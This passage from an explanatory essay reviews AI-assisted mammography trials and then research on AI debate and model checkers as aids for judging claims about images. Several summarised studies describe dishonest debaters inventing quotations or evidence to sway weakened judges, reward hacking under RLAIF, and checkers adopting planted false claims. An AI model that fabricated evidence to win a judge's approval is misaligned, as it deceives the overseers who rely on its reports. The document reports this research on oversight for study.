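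Part of this may have little to do with the AI. The session with AI always came second, and radiologists sometimes change their minds on a second reading of a borderline mammogram even without AI. The radiologists had also been calling back a third of the healthy women, so advice from a system set for ordinary screening was bound to lower that rate. But the pattern is a warning for annotation projects that show people a model's full description before asking what else is in the picture. An annotator who has noticed a faint cat may decide it was a curtain because the model's description doesn't include a cat.

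PRAIM carried this risk too, because its software tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as "normal". Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on untagged ones. They still referred 8,032 of the tagged mammograms for discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. It is unknown whether they would have found more cancers if they had spent as long on the tagged mammograms as on the untagged ones.

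### The Swedish randomised trial

Most of these studies either used old images or counted only the cancers that screening found. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and followed them for two years. The AI marked suspicious findings and sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

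The final results appeared in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are the most informative measure here because they include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial gives good evidence that AI support saved a lot of work without making screening much worse, but weaker evidence that fewer cancers were missed.

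The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but it depends partly on how many cancers screening finds. Lund University reports that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers. Some of those would otherwise have become interval cancers. Others would probably have been found at the next screening or grown too slowly to ever cause harm.

MASAI tested a whole screening workflow, so it cannot show how often radiologists overruled a correct mark. It does show that people and AI together can do at least as well as two people, despite the losses that arbitration caused in London. A larger trial in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening* reports that the trial uses the AI as a second reader, the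 arrangement that Warren and colleagues simulated. If the organisers record each overruled flag and follow the women for long enough, they could learn how arbitrators treat correct flags when the decision affects a real patient.

### From trained readers to paid annotators

The London readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience and read about 6,000 examinations a year, while a crowd worker may have had ten minutes of instruction. If specialists cannot tell correct flags from false ones when the sign is faint, there is little reason to expect annotators to do so with faint details in photographs. Some photographs are easier to judge because they show familiar things, such as cats.

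The harm done by overruling depends heavily on how often the model is right, which is the biggest difference between screening and image description. Only about 12% of the women the Google system flagged had cancer, so rejecting a doubtful flag was usually correct. Most statements in a good model's caption are true. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 claims about fine details were true. If annotators rejected true claims at the rate the London arbitrators rejected flags for the later cancers, and false claims at the rate they rejected flags for healthy women, they would reject 53 true claims and 22 false ones. About 70% of their rejections would be wrong, whereas in London 97% of the overruled women were free of cancer.

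Screening and annotation also differ in the harm a decision can do. A needless screening recall means worry, more tests and possibly a needle biopsy, so arbitrators are right to demand decent evidence before ordering a recall. Marking a caption's claim "cannot tell" harms nobody, so an annotation project has less excuse for forcing annotators to answer yes or no.

Annotators of photographs from the web also never get anything like a diagnosis to check their judgements against. Warren and colleagues could identify the 93 overruled cancers only because a national programme kept the images and followed the women for more than three years.

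The order of events in PRAIM is easier to copy. If annotators describe the upstairs window first, the software can show them the model's claim only when it disagrees with their description. As in PRAIM, this keeps their original observation on record and still has them consider the model's claim.

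## Models that help a judge who sees less

The AI systems in the screening studies could mark a place on a mammogram, but they could not explain what was there or answer a reader's doubts. A vision-language model can do both, so it could help an annotator find the evidence for a claim, but it can argue just as fluently for a false one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models defend rival answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner.

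Suppose two models debate what is in a dark upstairs window, and the judge has only a small copy of the photograph. The first model says there is a cat and might point to two bright dots as its eyes. The second says it is a curtain and might then show the same two dots in the window next door, where they are reflections of a street lamp. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, models trained to win debates should learn to give true answers, because an opponent could expose a false one. The paper stresses that the claim has to be tested for each kind of question.

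### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier they trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its ink.

In the debate, two programs had access to the whole image of a digit. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge had four or six pixels. The program whose digit the judge then rated more likely won. For each image, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits and counted the correct digit as the winner only if it beat all nine.

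| How the judge got its pixels | Correct with 4 pixels | Correct with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From a debate, wrong answer fixed in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| From a debate, any wrong answer counts as a win for the false side | 59.7% | 74.4% |

The dishonest program could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, and every pixel its opponent revealed also had to fit the wrong digit it had named. The last row shows that the dishonest program won far more often when it did not have to defend one particular digit.

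Certain lies still worked, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think these lies worked because the debaters could reveal only ink, and proving that a digit is not an 8 requires showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. A debate about photographs would likewise have to let a model show that something is absent, for example that a window is empty.

The researchers also played a version with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. The debaters could talk, draw rectangles and reveal one pixel each. If one said a spot was the cat's green eye, the other might call it a blade of grass, and the first could reply that grass would also be green above and below the spot. The researchers found it very hard to lie successfully, but the games were informal, and they left a proper experiment for later.

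Revealing real pixels to the judge helps only if the judge can tell what they mean. Two models debating whether an image contains a faint cat may agree on the exact grey value of every pixel in the window and disagree only about what those pixels show, in which case revealing them would not settle the debate.

### When the judge has to take the models' word

Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested a similar situation, using a language model that could not see images as the judge. The judge read each debater's description of the image and two rounds of argument.

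The debaters were four small vision-language models. For each pair, the researchers kept only the benchmark questions that the two models answered differently, so each model defended its own answer. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single adviser for the same number of rounds.

| Correct answers on disputed questions | Model alone | Judge with this model as sole adviser | Judge after debates involving this model |
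|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did best in every row, but the models that gained a lot were weak ones whose opponents were often right. For Qwen, the strongest model, the judge's verdict after a debate was only 5.5 points more accurate than Qwen's own answer. Results were also worse when the two debaters were very unequal in ability. Many of the questions required mathematics or college-level knowledge, so the judge may have helped by reasoning better than the debaters. Better reasoning would not help with a faint detail.

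As single advisers, all the models except Qwen convinced the judge more often than they were right, but in debates the models won roughly in proportion to their accuracy.

Adhikari and Lapata then trained two models on the judge's written explanations, without human labels, and tested them on held-out benchmarks. Training on explanations from debates raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 45.3% to 52.1% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 63.2% to 67.5%. With explanations from single-adviser sessions, the averages were 43.4% and 65.0%. The same judge wrote both sets, so its style of reasoning alone does not explain the gains from debate.

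A judge who can't see the image can catch a debater in a contradiction but may miss a consistent fabrication. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with a hallucinated description. They instructed the judge to prefer arguments that fit common sense. This helps the judge reject a false claim that a photograph of beads shows a leopard, but a model that correctly reported a kettle without a spout would probably lose to one that described an ordinary kettle.

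Training can make debaters more likely to invent evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses text tasks, researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The second debater then routinely made up quotations or falsely said that the first had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the first debater a chance to reply made the judge more reliable. Software can stop made-up quotations by checking them against the source. For images, the annotation tool could similarly cut each crop from the original file, so the judge doesn't have to rely on a debater's description of it.

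### Debaters that have to mark the image

*Debate with Images*, a 2026 conference paper by Fang, Hou and colleagues, required debaters to support their arguments with boxes, enlarged regions or other operations on the image. The debaters argued over whether a model's answer had misrepresented what the model saw, for example by leaving visible rubbish out of an advertisement for a beach. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on 582 cases.

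| Agreement with human labels | One judge, no debate | Majority vote of three models | Debate in words only | Debate with marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 69.2% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

Adding marks on the image to a verbal debate raised scores by 2 to 6 points. The gain was only 0.5 to 2.2 points on HallusionBench, whose questions are closer to plain perceptual claims. The judges were models that saw the whole image, so they were limited only by how well they could perceive it. The study used human labels as ground truth, so it could not credit a debater for a detail that people had missed.

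Zooming was the most useful single tool for Qwen. Qwen's accuracy was 73.3% when debaters could only zoom and 68.4% when they had every tool, perhaps because the extra tools distracted them. Image resolution also matters when models discuss a question without a separate judge. *DREAM* (2026) reports that using one fixed resolution for every image weakens the models' understanding of what the image shows and leads them to agree too readily.

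### What people do with a debate

The best recent evidence about human judges comes from text-based tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

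The gain is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which they had to unlearn. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

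Carro and colleagues review earlier work in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but did not reliably beat judges answering alone when the judges had the same information as the debaters. This suggests that debate could help an annotator looking at a shrunken photograph, who also has less information than the debaters.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested more directly when a critic helps, using programming and logic puzzles with AI judges. One model proposed an answer and another said whether it agreed. This helped in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own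 checking when it had a critic. The pattern is tentative with only five pairings, but it fits images well. To help much, a critic would need to see details the annotator misses and give the annotator something to check.

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so an annotation project could try one critique with an image crop before running a full debate.

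### Models as checkers

Many projects use a model instead of a human to judge whether each claim is true. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) examines what such judges miss by planting errors in correct answers about images, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador or mentioning a statue that isn't in the park. The paper tests Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5.

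| Task for the checker | What counted as a miss | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | The score was the same with and without the error | 25–48% |
| Choose between the correct and the faulty answer | It did not choose the correct one | 12–23% |
| Score the faulty answer with the correct one as a guide | It gave full marks | 15–22% |

The ranges cover the four models and several styles of instruction. The checkers appeared to do best when choosing between two answers, preferring the original to a faulty version in 77–88% of cases. But they preferred the original just as often when the researchers had only made changes that human reviewers considered harmless, such as rewording. The checkers may have been responding partly to the change itself and not to the error. If so, their choices would provide very little training signal about which details are true, although some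 of the "harmless" changes may have made the answers slightly worse.

Checkers sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation but did not lower the score. More reasoning did not reliably help. Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review where fine visual detail matters. They did not measure how many errors people would have caught unaided, because their reviewers saw the correct version beside the faulty one.

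#### A false sentence and the image that refutes it

A checker has to look at the image with the claim already in mind, and this can go badly wrong. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer, inserting one false sentence at the start of that reasoning. In one example, a model that had correctly seen a black cap answered "red" after the inserted sentence said the cap was red.

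The researchers used 1,000 questions each about photographs, charts and images of mathematics problems, and counted only those that a model answered correctly on its own. On photographs, a neutral sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94%. With the false sentence, the models gave the right answer only 49.8% of the time and adopted the false one 46.0% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, recovered in 84% of cases and the worst, ERNIE-4.5-VL, in 16%. Being confident beforehand did not help, as recovery averaged 47.5% on questions that a model had answered with more than 99% confidence.

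When a written description replaced the photograph, recovery rose to 86%. The gap was smaller for charts (69% from the image, 79% from text) and mathematics (78% and 87%). Part of the gap on photographs may be because the description states the colour, while a model has to work it out from the image. But these models had already shown they could work out the colour.

Measurements of two models' internal attention showed that it stayed concentrated on the object in question even when the models went on to adopt the false statement. The models' reasoning almost never included any doubt about the statement.

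Most checkers read a claim in the user's prompt, not in their own reasoning. Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL's recovery on photographs from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma's from 84% to 37%. A developer would therefore have to test each model with the claim placed where it will appear in use.

Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points, but it also lowered some models' accuracy when the inserted statement was true. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy in that case fell from 100% to about 80%. Training on examples of successful checking worked much better. InternVL3.5-8B's recovery across all three kinds of question rose from 61% to 88%, and it kept more than 93% of its correct answers when the inserted statement was true.

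#### Tireless, but with shared blind spots

The case for model checkers is strongest where people do worst, such as on rare errors and very long descriptions. A model can check each claim in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier claims, and can examine an image crop for each one at little cost.

If a model checker makes the same mistake every time, training passes that mistake on to the model being trained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on text tasks, AI judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake. They overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrate stronger ones. A model checker can therefore wrongly reject true claims from a model that sees more than it does, just as a human annotator can.

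Suppose a model makes 100 false claims, and a checking model shares the misperception behind 40 of them. It passes those 40 and overlooks 12 of the other 60, so 52 get through. Adding a second checking model with the same misperceptions would reduce that to about 42. Adding a person who misses 60% of false claims would instead reduce it to about 31, if the person's misses are unrelated to the models', even though the person is a worse checker than either model. It therefore makes sense to use scarce human attention on claims the models have passed, as well as on those they dispute.

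### An experiment with a handicapped human judge

None of these studies combines an image with known content, a human judge who sees less of it than the models do, and models with a proven advantage in perception. Large photographs would make such a test fairly easy to set up. The models would get the original file, the judge would get a copy too small to show the details in question, and the experimenters would check those details in advance with a closer photograph or a visit to the scene. Half the claims should be false, and some pairs of photographs should look identical as small copies but differ in the originals. The experimenters also need to confirm that the models outperform the judges on these questions, since Elasky and colleagues found no benefit without such a gap.

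Different groups of people could then judge the claims with no help, with one adviser, with a debate in words, or with a debate in which each model may reveal a few crops. A fifth group should get the crops without arguments. If that group does as well as the group with the full debate, the arguments are unnecessary. The experimenters should report false rejections and false acceptances separately, because an adviser that only makes people more trusting would reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, they would need about 350 independent judgements in each group.

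Small copies test only whether models can lead people to details that people would recognise. The retinal photographs described earlier would make a harder test, because a model can tell a patient's sex from them, which ophthalmologists can't do without special training. Two models would have to argue over something that a doctor can see but not interpret. An honest debater might succeed by pointing to a measurable feature, such as the branching of the blood vessels. But a dishonest debater could just as easily make up a rule about blood vessels, and the judge would need other photographs of patients whose sex is known to find out which rule works.
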